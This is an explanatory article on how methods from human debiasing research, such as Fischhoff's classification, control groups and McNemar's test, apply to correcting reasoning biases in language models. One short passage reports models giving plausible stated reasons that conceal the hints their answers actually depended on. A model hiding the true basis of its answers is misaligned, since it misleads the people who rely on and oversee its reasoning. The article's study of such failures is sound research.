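# Human debiasing research as a guide to correcting biased reasoning in language models

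## Biases in human judgment and in language models

A reasoning bias is a systematic departure of judgments from a stated norm, such as the rules of probability or the principle that irrelevant wording should not affect a judgment. Debiasing is any intervention meant to reduce a bias. Psychologists have tried to debias people for about fifty years, using warnings, exercises, training courses and clearer ways of presenting a problem. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make some errors that look much like human ones, and engineers now try many of the same remedies on them. It is unclear how much engineers can learn from the results in humans.

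Much of the human research goes back to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they proposed that people estimate probabilities and quantities with heuristics, mental shortcuts that replace a hard calculation with an easier judgment. These shortcuts usually work well. For example, people judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks, and nearer objects usually do look sharper. But in haze, the same habit leads people to overestimate distances. An observer who knows the conditions can predict the direction of this error.

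### Anchoring, framing and base-rate neglect

Anchoring occurs when a starting number pulls an estimate toward it. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number that came up, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among participants who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The number on the wheel is a biasing cue, a feature of a problem that shifts the answer although it should not.

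Framing effects are changes in people's preferences when the same options are described differently. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of 152 students, 72 percent chose the certain option. Another 155 students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, and only 22 percent chose the certain option when it was described as 400 people dying.

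Base-rate neglect is the failure to give due weight to how common something is. In an experiment from the 1974 article, participants read short personality sketches, supposedly of people picked at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. Some participants were told that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. Both sets of participants gave essentially the same probabilities that a sketch described an engineer. One sketch, of an able, motivated and well-liked 30-year-old named Dick, was designed to reveal nothing about his profession. Participants in both conditions gave a probability of 0.5 that he was an engineer. With no sketch at all, they answered 0.7 and 0.3 respectively, so they could use the proportions but ignored them once they had a description.

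The norm for base rates is Bayes' rule, the formula for combining a starting probability with new evidence. Anchoring and framing require only a weaker norm, that answers should agree when only the anchor or the wording changes. A researcher can therefore detect anchoring without knowing how many African countries belong to the United Nations, and a student who picks the certain option under both descriptions passes the framing test whether or not that option is the better choice. Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, since someone who answers 90 after every spin of the wheel shows no anchoring but is badly wrong.

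### Bias and noise

A wrong answer on its own is not evidence of bias, because judgments also scatter at random. Kahneman, in an interview that Nesterak published as *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, called the average of a set of errors bias and their variability noise. The two add up in a simple way:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose three appraisers value a house at 110, 120 and 130 when its true value is 100. Their errors are 10, 20 and 30. The bias is the average error, 20. The noise is the standard deviation of the errors, about 8.2. The square of the bias (400) plus the square of the noise (67) equals the average of the three squared errors (467). Averaging the three valuations gives 120, which removes the noise but leaves all of the bias.

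Noise is easier to measure than bias because measuring it doesn't require knowing the right answer. Kahneman recommends a "noise audit", in which a firm gives the same realistic case to several employees who do the same job and measures how much their judgments differ. Executives at an insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10 percent, but the actual figure was nearer 55 percent. Measuring bias requires either the right answer or a second version of the problem without the biasing cue.

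Kahneman also uses "bias" for the psychological mechanism that produces the average error. Two judges may err by the same amount in the same direction because of different mechanisms, so a remedy that helps one may do nothing for the other.

### Disputes over the norm

Any claim that a debiasing method worked assumes a correct answer, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long disputed some of the answers his colleagues accept. In a passage that Gigerenzer (1991) quotes, Kahneman and Tversky held that researchers show an error by comparing responses with an established fact or an accepted rule. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, challenged the choice of rule. In the Linda problem, people read a description suggesting that Linda is a feminist, then say whether she is more probably a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85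 percent choose the second, although two things together cannot be more probable than one of them alone. Gigerenzer replied that "probable" in ordinary English can mean "plausible", and that perhaps 20 to 50 percent of participants take "bank teller" to imply "not a feminist". He added that some statisticians refuse to apply probability theory to single events. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that most people follow the rule when asked whether someone is more likely to die within a week or within a year. Gigerenzer's view is that a rule does not apply everywhere just because people sometimes follow it. His objection is strong where the wording allows a sensible second reading, but much weaker for the wheel-of-fortune experiment, in which participants could see that the number came from chance.

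Researchers who test language models face the same problem. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) takes its norms from Bayes' rule and expected value maximisation, and gives half marks to an answer that either sound or biased reasoning could produce. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, illustrate one bias with an electrician and a therapist, one wearing overalls and the other a shirt and dress trousers. They treat it as biased to guess that the well-dressed one is the therapist. This is harder to defend, because clothes are evidence about occupation and Bayes' rule favours that guess. A debiasing method that stopped a model from making it would raise the model's score but make its judgment worse.

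Anchoring tests can go wrong in a similar way, since a number in a question is often there because it is informative. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) handles this by presenting the same number sometimes as the output of a random generator and sometimes as a figure from a reliable source. A shift towards the number is an error when it is random but may be reasonable when it comes from a reliable source.

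### What a language model is

A language model is a program that continues text, and it learns to do this through training rather than from hand-written rules. It consists of many simple, connected processing units, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, until its performance improves. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of human writing.

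Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its existing weights. Some fine-tuning uses examples of good answers, and some uses feedback from raters, people who judge the model's answers, to shift the weights towards answers they prefer. Human habits of judgment can enter through the training text or the raters. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) lists both as sources of bias, along with the design of the network.

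In ordinary use, the model's weights stay fixed. The user supplies a prompt, the text the model responds to, which contains the question, any instructions and perhaps some documents. In a longer conversation, the model also receives the earlier exchanges, including its own answers, with each new question. All this text together is the context.

The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how it picks. At temperature 0, the software takes the most probable word each time, so the same prompt should give the same answer. At temperature 1, it draws a word at random according to the probabilities, which researchers call sampling, so ten runs of the same question may give several different answers.

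Chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Users at first had to ask for it in the prompt, but developers now train "reasoning models" to produce it by default. Each word the model writes affects the probabilities of the next, so the written steps can change the answer. However, they are not always a reliable record of how the model reached it. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) cites experiments in which models gave plausible reasons for answers that depended on hints that did not appear in the written reasoning.

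### Psychological tests on models

*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2023) was an early attempt to treat a language model as a participant in psychology experiments. Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 twelve classic problems. It solved six, and its six errors were all ones that people commonly make. On the Linda problem, for example, it judged Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. On a base-rate problem about taxis, which people usually get wrong, it came close to the right answer. In a separate set of choices between gambles, GPT-3 showed three of six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had found in people, including framing effects.

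But small changes to the problems led GPT-3 to make mistakes. The taxi problem states that 15 percent of the cabs are blue and 85 percent are green, yet when Binz and Schulz asked for the probability that the cab in an accident was black, GPT-3 answered 20 percent. In a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over, it picked the right two cards in the original order but not when the order was changed. Binz and Schulz suspected that GPT-3's training data included the well-known versions of the problems. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-like models* (Stella, Hills and Kenett, 2023) discusses whether a human-like answer comes from a process like the human one or from repeating what people have written. The difference matters for debiasing because a remedy that works on the textbook wording of the Linda problem may only have led the model to repeat the textbook's solution.

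GPT-3 is now several generations old, and later researchers have tried to avoid these weaknesses. Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs*, wrote new problems about university admissions that no model could have seen. They describe patterns that "functionally resemble" human bias, without making a claim about the cause.

Kraishan used 30 management decisions, each in a version with a biasing cue and a version without, and sampled every version ten times at temperature 1. The score for each pair was

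s = k × (mean answer with the cue − mean answer without it) ÷ (n − 1)

Here n is the number of options on the answer scale, and k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the model's answer shifts in the same direction as people's answers do. If the cue moves the model's mean answer from 5 to 7 on an eleven-point scale, and people would shift the same way, s is 0.2. Averaging over ten runs removes most of the random variation from the score.

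Across the seven models tested, anchoring was the only bias that ran in the same direction as in people, and framing reliably ran in the opposite direction. The tests used only five problems for each bias, and the models were older than the strongest of late 2026, so this is thin evidence about models in general. It is enough, though, to show that models don't always err in the same direction as people. If a model's framing error runs opposite to the human one, correcting for the human framing effect will make the model's error worse.

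### When a human finding should predict a model result

A finding about people should predict a model result only if people and models share the cause of the error and the remedy acts on that cause in the same way. Similar wrong answers don't show that either condition holds. For example, a person might prefer items early in a list because their attention flags, in which case a rest would help. Song and colleagues attribute some order effects in models to a feature of the network that lets each word draw only on the words before it, which no equivalent of a rest would change. Shuffling the list could still help both, because it changes the order of the items, which is the only part of the cause they share.

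Developers can also try to correct a model's biases by retraining its weights, a remedy psychologists never had for people. A course in judgment has to change each person separately, and the teacher has no access to what it changes in their heads. Fine-tuning changes a file, so every later copy of the model includes the change, along with any new errors on questions the model used to answer correctly.

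Whoever runs a language model can clear its context, but a person who has watched the wheel stop at 65 cannot choose to forget it. Tversky and Kahneman had to give the two descriptions of the disease problem to separate groups, because anyone who had answered one would remember it when reading the other. The same model can be given both, each in a fresh context. In one experiment, Echterhoff and colleagues left a model's earlier admissions decisions in the context to test whether they would anchor the next one. Deleting those decisions removes the cue completely, but it does not affect biases that training has put into the weights.

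Finally, the same model can be run as often as one likes. A noise audit needs many underwriters, whereas Kraishan collected 12,350 responses from seven models. Repetition on that scale makes the scatter in a model's judgments easy to measure and to average out. But all runs of one model use the same weights, so an error that those weights produce every time will remain in the average, as the error of 20 did in the three house valuations.

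## Fischhoff's classification of debiasing methods

In *Debiasing* (1982), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff compared attempts to remove a bias with destructive testing, in which engineers learn where they can trust a design by loading it until it fails. Researchers similarly test a psychological finding by trying to remove the bias. If the bias survives every attempt, it is robust. If an attempt removes it, people judge better and the researchers have a clue to its cause.

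Fischhoff classified debiasing methods by the assumed source of the bias, which could be the task, the judge (the person making the judgment), or a mismatch between the two. He reprinted the classification in *Prejudices about Bias* (1985) with a summary of the studies' findings.

### The three diagnoses

If the task is at fault, people may be reasoning well and only look biased because of the experiment. Fischhoff divides faulty tasks into unfair and misunderstood ones. An unfair task might give people too little reason to try, have unclear instructions, or require answers in an awkward form. The remedies are to raise the stakes, clarify the instructions, ask fewer questions, offer a better way to answer, and discourage participants from second-guessing the experimenter.

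A task is misunderstood when the participant and the experimenter have different problems in mind. The participant may be making a deliberate mistake to see how a system responds, or may use a word such as "probability" in another sense. The question may also have no right answer until the participant adds assumptions. Gigerenzer's objection to the Linda problem falls in this category. If such an objection is correct, there is no bias to correct, and the test or the norm has to change.

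If the judge is at fault, the remedy depends on whether the judge can improve. For judges who can, Fischhoff lists four steps of increasing effort:

1. Warn that a bias is possible, without saying what it is.
2. Describe the direction of the bias, and perhaps its usual size.
3. Give feedback on the person's own errors.
4. Train the person at length, with feedback, coaching and whatever else it takes to master the task.

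Even a warning alone differs from telling people to try harder, because the warning implies that the error is systematic and that they need instruction. Researchers still use these steps. Sellier and colleagues (2019), for example, tested training games built on all four.

Where training fails or costs too much, Fischhoff thinks it may be best to "give up on people". An organisation can replace the judge with a better procedure, such as a statistical formula. It can plan for error by staying ready for surprises whenever it acts on a judgment. Or it can recalibrate, correcting the judgments afterwards by a fixed rule. For example, engineers at Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board regularly underestimated how long repairs would take. When the board doubled their estimates, it forecast the available power more accurately.

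Recalibration works only when the error is predictable in size and direction, and it does not remove noise. Suppose three engineers estimate 8, 10 and 12 days for a repair that takes 20. Doubling their estimates gives 16, 20 and 24, which average to the correct value but lie twice as far apart.

A mismatch means that people have the ability a task needs, but the way the task is posed doesn't bring it out. One remedy is restructuring, which changes how people work through the problem. They might write down what they know, look for evidence against the answer they prefer, split the problem into familiar parts, imagine other situations they could have faced, or restate the problem in different terms. The other is education, under which Fischhoff lists relying on experts in the subject and teaching judgment from childhood.

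### What the early studies found

Fischhoff's 1982 review covered two biases. Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know how something turned out, to exaggerate how well they could have predicted it. Overconfidence is being surer of one's answers than their accuracy justifies. Fischhoff examined every published study that he could interpret as an attempt to fix flaws in the experimental task. None of these fixes consistently reduced the biases, and he found little evidence that they reduced them at all. This makes it hard to dismiss the two biases as products of careless experiments. Fischhoff left open whether other biases would be as resistant.

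Attempts to improve the judge worked better, but mainly at the most demanding step. Milkman, Chugh and Bazerman (2009) report in *How Can Decision Making Be Improved?* that Fischhoff found very little benefit from warnings, descriptions of the bias or a dose of feedback, and only moderate gains even from intensive personal feedback. They thought these findings had held up for 25 years. In a later summary, Fischhoff was more hopeful, writing that training works, particularly when it draws on an understanding of how people think.

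Slovic and Fischhoff had given an example of such understanding in 1977. They suspected that hindsight bias arises because people who know an outcome fail to use other things they know. According to Milkman and colleagues, participants resisted the bias better when Slovic and Fischhoff gave them evidence that pointed away from the actual outcome.

People seldom get the training they need from ordinary experience. Fischhoff names four conditions for learning good judgment: plenty of practice on similar tasks, clear outcomes, rewards for accuracy, and an admission that there is something to learn. American weather forecasters meet all four, and when they are 70 percent confident of rain, it rains about 70 percent of the time. Many other experts work on systems so complex that nobody can tell whether a judgment was sound or lucky, and their employers may reward them for good news.

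One restructuring exercise seemed to reduce many biases, but a later study cast doubt on it. In 1979 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people to consider how they would have answered if a neglected piece of information, such as a base rate or a sample size, had been different. People then gave that information more weight, and the researchers believed they had found a quick remedy for many biases. But in 1984 Fischhoff and Bar-Hillel tried the same exercise with information that people had been right to ignore, and people gave that more weight too. Fischhoff concluded that the exercise probably just disrupted people's usual answers. If most people give the same biased answer, almost any disruption will lower the measured bias, "making confusion look like wisdom". A drop in bias is therefore weak evidence that a remedy works unless people also show that they understand the problem better.

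### Incentives and accountability

Raising the stakes is the task repair that economists most often ask for. *A User's Guide to Debiasing* (Soll, Milkman and Payne, 2015) describes decades of mixed results. Payment often helps when people need self-control, as in losing weight or quitting smoking. It helps much less with biases that don't come from a lack of effort or attention. This fits the wheel-of-fortune experiment, in which paying for accuracy did not reduce anchoring.

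Payment can even make judgment worse, because people put the extra effort into the wrong method. In a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, participants could use a formula that worked well. Those rewarded for accuracy were more likely to try to improve on the formula with their own ideas, and they did worse than those who weren't rewarded.

Accountability, the expectation of having to explain a decision to others, works in a similar way. It makes a bad decision worse for the person who made it, so people put in more effort. Soll and colleagues cite evidence that accountability helps people ignore sunk costs, which are past expenses they can't recover. They expect accountability to help only people who know the correct rule and how to apply it.

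One kind of incentive is designed specifically for overconfidence. A proper scoring rule gives people their best expected score when they state their true confidence. Under a common version, the penalty is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Someone with a 90 percent chance of being right expects a penalty of

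0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.09

for saying 90 percent. Saying 80 percent raises the expected penalty only to 0.10. High confidence therefore earns very little extra, and Fischhoff thinks this is what people learn from practice with such rules. They state less confidence across the board, which lowers overconfidence because most people start out too confident. He doubts that they come to know any better which of their answers are right.

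### Two later schemes

Larrick (2004), in *Debiasing*, sorts debiasing strategies by what they give people. Motivational strategies use incentives or accountability to give people a reason to do better. Cognitive strategies give them a better way of thinking, such as applying statistical rules or considering the opposite, which means finding reasons why one's first judgment may be wrong before settling on it. Technological strategies give them a tool, such as a formula or decision software. Larrick also treats adoption as a separate problem, since people often resist methods that would help them.

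Soll and colleagues build on Fischhoff but use two classes, modifying the person and modifying the environment. They point out that a change to the environment can either improve people's thinking or work around a bias without changing how they think. For example, a graph of how savings grow over time helps employees think about retirement more accurately, while a plan that takes extra savings only out of future pay rises gets around their dislike of losing current income. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias*, a review for management researchers, uses "debiasing" only for work on the person and calls changes to the environment "choice architecture", so conclusions about debiasing in that narrow sense don't cover changes to the environment.

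These schemes can classify the same remedy differently. Fischhoff treats payment for accuracy as a repair to the task, Larrick puts it in a separate motivational class, and Soll and colleagues consider it a change to the environment. Fischhoff prescribes a formula for judges who cannot improve, while Soll and colleagues count using a formula among the ways to modify the person. Fischhoff's scheme is the most useful for comparing people with language models because it ties each remedy to a supposed cause of the error.

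### Counterparts for a language model

Most of Fischhoff's remedies have a rough equivalent that an engineer could try on a model.

| Diagnosis | Remedy for a person | Counterpart for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair task | Clarify instructions, ask fewer questions, offer a better way to answer | Clarified task: plain wording, one question per context, a suitable answer format |
| Unfair task | Raise the stakes | None at the moment of answering |
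| Misunderstood task | Find out how the person read the question | Reword ambiguous terms and see whether the answer changes |
| Judge who can improve | Warn of the bias or describe it | Warning prompt |
| Judge who can improve | Give personal feedback | Worked examples in the prompt, including corrected answers of the model's own |
| Judge who can improve | Train at length | Fine-tuning |
| Judge who cannot improve | Replace the judge | A calculator or formula |
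| Judge who cannot improve | Recalibrate the judgments | Recalibrated output: software adjusts each answer by a fixed rule |
| Judge who cannot improve | Plan for error | Safety margins and human review |
| Mismatch | Restructure the problem | Rewritten prompt |
| Mismatch | Educate from childhood | Different pretraining text |

The comparison between people and models is weakest where the classification separates the judge from the task. A psychologist can warn people a day before giving them a problem, so any effect of the warning must come from a change in the people. A model with fixed weights receives the warning and the problem as a single text, and it retains neither once the user clears the context. In that sense, a warning prompt modifies the task, even though it reads like advice to a judge. Worked examples in a prompt also modify the task, because they leave the weights unchanged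 even though they look like training.

"Beware of base-rate neglect" is a warning, and "start from the share of engineers in the group" is closer to restructuring, but both reach the model as a few more words of context. This makes improvements harder to interpret. When a warning prompt improves a model's answers, the model may have corrected for a bias, or it may have received an easier question. To help tell which, a developer could use Fischhoff and Bar-Hillel's check and try the same prompt on problems where the base rate deserves no weight, to see whether the model starts using it anyway. The added words can also do harm, since an instruction to ignore the number 65 puts 65 into the context a second time.

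Incentives have no clear counterpart while a model is answering. A user can promise the model a reward, but the promise only adds text to the prompt. Developers do reward models during fine-tuning, but that reward changes the weights before the model answers, so it is closer to training than to raising the stakes. This gap may not matter much, since incentives mainly help people who aren't trying hard enough, and users of many reasoning models can directly set how much the model reasons before it answers. Accountability carries over only in part, because a prompt can require a justification but the model does not face the social consequences that make people more careful with theirs.

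The idea of a judge who "cannot improve" also means something different for language models. Fischhoff applied it partly to cases where improvement would cost too much, and that practical sense still holds. A hospital that rents access to a model and cannot change its weights has to treat the model as incorrigible, even though the developer can fine-tune it. But the label means little as a description of a permanent trait when someone can change the weights that produce the error.

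Fine-tuning can also give a model thousands of similar problems with a known answer to each, conditions that weather forecasters have and most experts lack. It fails when raters reward answers they like over accurate ones, much as employers do when they reward experts for good news.

Recalibration may be easier with a model than with a person, because an engineer can run the model on a large set of problems with known answers and measure the size and direction of its errors. The correction has to be based on that model's own errors, because they may be in the opposite direction from people's, as in Kraishan's framing problems. The engineer also has to measure each new version of the model, since its errors may have changed.

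## How to test whether a correction worked

Measured bias can fall after a remedy for reasons other than the remedy itself. People may do better on a second test because they have practised, because its questions are easier, or because they have worked out what the researcher hopes to see. Psychologists have experimental designs that guard against each of these errors, but many studies use them only in part. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025) examined 54 randomised trials of debiasing training for students in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, and rated every trial as having an unclear or high risk of flaws that could distort its result.

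### Control groups

With random assignment, chance determines who gets the training. If people choose when to train, those who sign up early may already be better judges. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, faced this problem when they tested a video game meant to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Business students chose when to play, and all solved a business case in class. The researchers counted students who had played before the class as trained and the rest as untrained.

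The trained students scored slightly higher on a short test of reflective thinking, which could be an effect of the game or a sign that the groups differed from the start. Sellier and colleagues therefore separately compared the 50 students who played the game within a day before or after the case, because their sign-up dates hardly differed. The trained students still did better. This makes self-selection a less likely explanation, but the sample was small, and random assignment would have prevented the problem.

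A control group that does nothing can only show that the training is better than nothing. An active control group spends the same time on a similar task that lacks the supposed active ingredient. *Absence of evidence or evidence of absence* describes a closely matched control group in research on computer exercises that train people's attention. Both groups see the same material for the same time and respond in the same way, but the type of material predicts where a target will appear only in the training group.

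Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, randomly assigned people to play a debiasing game or watch a training video about the same biases. This comparison can show that the game worked better than the video, but without an untrained group it cannot show how much of the improvement in both groups came from taking the test a second time.

When the remedy is a prompt, the active control is another prompt of similar length that asks for care without mentioning the bias, since any added text may change a model's answers. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) matches its prompts more closely. Both prompts in a pair discuss the same mental shortcut, but one recommends trusting it and the other recommends doubting it. For example, one prompt encourages the bias by saying that items listed first "may deserve closer consideration". Compared with that prompt, a remedy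 could look good only because the comparison prompt made the model worse. A team testing a remedy would therefore also need a prompt that recommends neither trusting nor doubting the shortcut.

For fine-tuning, the control is a copy of the model fine-tuned on a similar amount of neutral data. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) included this control in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. Copies of a model are identical before fine-tuning, so they don't need to be randomly assigned to the correction or the control. The problems, however, should be split at random between training and test.

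### Tests before, after and later

A pretest records how biased people were before the training. If the posttest used the same questions, people might remember their earlier answers. Researchers therefore write parallel forms, which are sets of different questions meant to be equally hard. Morewedge and colleagues wrote three forms and rotated them, so that each form was the pretest for some people and the posttest for others. Any difference in difficulty between the forms then roughly cancels out.

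Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, used one form of the test before training and another afterwards, and recognised that the two might not be equally sensitive. But they also gave both forms to an untrained group, which let them estimate how much scores change without training.

A delayed retest shows whether an improvement lasts. Aczel and colleagues waited four weeks, and Morewedge and colleagues waited eight weeks in one experiment and twelve in another. Such retests are uncommon. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) found only 12 suitable studies with a retest after at least two weeks. Participants also drop out before the retest. In the eight-week experiment, 243 people finished the first session and 196 completed the retest. If the most biased people had dropped out,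 the average would have improved without anyone changing. The game and video groups lost people at about the same rate, so dropouts are unlikely to explain the difference between them.

Engineers can give a model with fixed weights the same test before and after changing the prompt, because the model retains nothing from the first run. But an engineer who keeps rewriting the prompt until the score rises on fifty problems has fitted the prompt to those problems. The team should develop the correction on one set of problems and test the final version on another set that it hasn't used before.

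Choosing test problems because the model failed them creates another false improvement. Suppose a model gives the biased answer half the time on each of 100 problems. A team runs each problem once, keeps the 50 or so that the model got wrong, and runs those again. The model will get about 25 of them right even without a correction. The team should therefore do new runs on the same problems for both the correction and the control.

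Retesting a correction is useful after further fine-tuning, after the provider replaces the model, or late in a long conversation, when the correction is only a small part of the context. Waiting eight weeks would test nothing, because time alone does not change fixed weights.

### New problems and real decisions

Near transfer is improvement on new problems that resemble those used in training, while far transfer is improvement on problems that differ in content, format, setting or type of bias. Researchers who test only near transfer can mistake a memorised trick for better judgment. Morewedge and colleagues tested a game that taught people to handle confirmation bias in three kinds of problem. They therefore included three other kinds in the test and scored them separately.

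Researchers learn most about real decisions when people don't know anyone is measuring their bias. Sellier and colleagues used a case in which each student led a motor-racing team and had to decide whether to race in cold weather. Careful reading of two graphs links cold weather to engine failure. The case did not resemble the training game, the course outline did not mention the case, and different staff ran the two. Of the trained students, 58.8 percent chose to race, compared with 72.2 percent of the untrained students.

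Sellier and colleagues adapted the case from a well-known teaching exercise about the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. They changed its name and some details so that students could not find the solution online, and excluded 26 students who were not certain that the case was new to them. Familiarity is a problem for other standard tests too. *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test* warns that many participants may already know the questions in that test, a popular measure of whether people check an intuitive answer. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. People tend to answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

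Language models may also know the famous problems already, as Binz and Schulz suspected of GPT-3. Researchers can ask students whether they have seen a problem before and exclude those who have, but a model's report of what it has seen is unreliable. Newly written problems are safer, and a small change to an old problem can expose memorisation. For example, if a bat costs $1 and the bat and ball together cost $1.10, the ball costs 10 cents, and a model that answers 5 cents is probably repeating the textbook solution.

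Transfer tests for models need held-out tasks and held-out biases, which are types of problem and types of bias that were absent from training. A model fine-tuned to ignore a user's suggested answer might have learned only to disregard one phrase, so the test should word each biasing cue in several ways, including some that never appeared in training. If the model will review loan files, some test problems should be loan files as long and cluttered as real ones.

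### Demand effects

A demand effect occurs when participants guess the purpose of a study and change their behaviour because of it. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 52 studies in which researchers told participants the study's purpose. On average, responses moved towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations. The results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find a shift of 0.89 towards the hypothesis or 0.46 away from it. Yet *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025), with 2,254 participants, found that telling people the hypothesis changed their beliefs about the study but not their behaviour.

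Even a small demand effect matters in debiasing studies. Swaryandini and colleagues put the average benefit of debiasing training at 0.26 standard deviations, barely more than the average demand effect, and participants can easily guess the purpose of a course on avoiding bias. An active control helps only if people expect as much from it as from the real training. *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies* recommends asking participants what they expected to improve. In the studies it reviewed, researchers asked only at the end, when people's experience of the training may already have changed their answers.

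Showing people both versions of a problem can hide a bias that would affect them in ordinary life, where a decision usually comes in only one form. Someone who reads both descriptions of the disease problem may notice that the programmes are the same and answer consistently, though either description alone might have swayed them. A test with both versions therefore partly measures whether people can spot and repair a contradiction.

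People who see both versions of a problem don't always work out the purpose of the study. Lambdin and Shaffer (2009), in *Are within-subjects designs transparent?*, gave psychology students both versions of several classic problems and asked them to guess the hypothesis. Most could not. But people can answer consistently without guessing the hypothesis, so showing them both versions may still affect their answers.

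With a model, testers can avoid this difficulty by giving every problem in the test its own fresh context. Separating only the two versions of each problem is not enough, because a run of similar questions can reveal the pattern of the test.

Demand effects can still occur. A prompt that warns of anchoring also reveals which change the researcher wants, so the team can include problems on which following the warning too eagerly gives the wrong answer. A problem written in the style of a psychology experiment may also lead the model to draw on what it has learned about such experiments. Using ordinary-looking problems reduces this risk.

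### Why a lower bias score is not enough

A remedy may lower a bias score merely by disrupting the usual answers, as Fischhoff concluded his own restructuring exercise had done. The results below are invented. They cover 100 problems where the intuitive answer is wrong and 100 where it is right, and each problem has two possible answers.

| Model's behaviour | Intuitive answers when intuition is wrong | Correct answers when intuition is wrong | Correct answers when intuition is right |
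|---|---|---|---|
| Before the remedy | 60 | 40 | 96 |
| Refuses half the questions | 30 | 20 | 48 |
| Answers at random | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always rejects the intuitive answer | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Reasons better | 20 | 80 | 96 |

The first column of numbers is a typical bias score, and it falls in every case after the first. It falls most for the model that always rejects the intuitive answer. This is an extreme case of overcorrection, which happens when an intervention pushes judgments past the norm or makes right answers wrong. The model's total of correct answers drops from 136 to 100, but a team that tested only the first kind of problem would report a perfect result.

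The racing case has the same limitation. Withdrawing was the right decision, so training that only made students more cautious would also have reduced the number who raced. Sellier and colleagues found that lower confidence did not explain the result. A second case in which racing was the right choice would have tested more directly whether the training only made students more cautious.

Some scores reward random answers outright. Huang and colleagues measure whether a model favours the first option in a list with

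position independence = 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

where p is the share of questions on which the model picks the first option. The score is 0 if the model always picks the first option and 1 if it does so half the time. With two options, tossing a coin earns a perfect score. On the opinion questions that Huang and colleagues used, random choice would pick the first option only 36.8 percent of the time, because some questions have more than two options. Random answers would then score 0.74, while a model with a mild preference for the first option could score 1.

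Refusals are also hard to score. Social stereotypes are a separate subject from reasoning biases, but questions about them raise the same scoring problem. Huang and colleagues found that such questions produced almost no stereotyped answers but many refusals. Refusals and unreadable answers are like participants who drop out of a study, so a team should count them separately and keep them in the total.

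A correction may also damage abilities that the bias test does not cover. Huang and colleagues altered models' internal states while the models were running, which lowered bias scores by 26 to 32 percent. But for one model, the correction for judgment biases lowered scores on tests of general ability by up to 19 percentage points.

### McNemar's test on paired decisions

Suppose a model decides on 500 loan applications, each in two versions. One version says 90 percent of similar borrowers repay, and the other says 10 percent default. The facts are the same, so the decision should be too. The model decides 440 applications the same way in both versions. It approves another 40 only under the "repay" wording and 20 only under the "default" wording.

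McNemar's test asks whether such an imbalance could easily arise by chance. It uses only the 60 applications on which the decision flipped. If the wording had no systematic effect, a flip would be equally likely in either direction, as with a coin toss, and one would expect about 30 each way. With b flips one way and c the other, the test statistic is

(b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = (40 − 20)² ÷ (40 + 20) = 400 ÷ 60 ≈ 6.7

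When the wording has no systematic effect, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5 percent of the time, so a value of 6.7 is fairly strong evidence of a framing effect. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses this test in an automated search for factors that affect models' decisions without appearing in their stated reasons.

The 440 unchanged decisions do not enter the statistic, but they do count in the effect size. The "repay" wording raises the approval rate by 20 in 500, or 4 percentage points. The total number of flips is also worth reporting, because with 60 flips each way the statistic would be 0 even though almost a quarter of the decisions had changed.

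Suppose the team adds a remedy and the flips become 36 and 22. The statistic falls to 196 ÷ 58, about 3.4, which is below 3.84. This does not show that the remedy removed the bias, because the net shift has fallen only from 20 applications to 14. Similar caution applies to the results on problems about statistics in the study by Aczel and colleagues. People who had compared different examples of the same bias did clearly better than the untrained group, while people who had only heard a presentation did not. But a direct comparison of the two trained groups showed no clear difference.

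The team therefore has to compare the remedy with the control directly. For each application, it can score the shift between wordings as +1, 0 or −1 under each condition, subtract one score from the other, and test whether the average difference is zero. If the problems have right answers, the team can also compare accuracy using McNemar's test, where b is the number of problems the model got right only with the remedy and c is the number it got right only with the control.

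### Counting problems instead of answers

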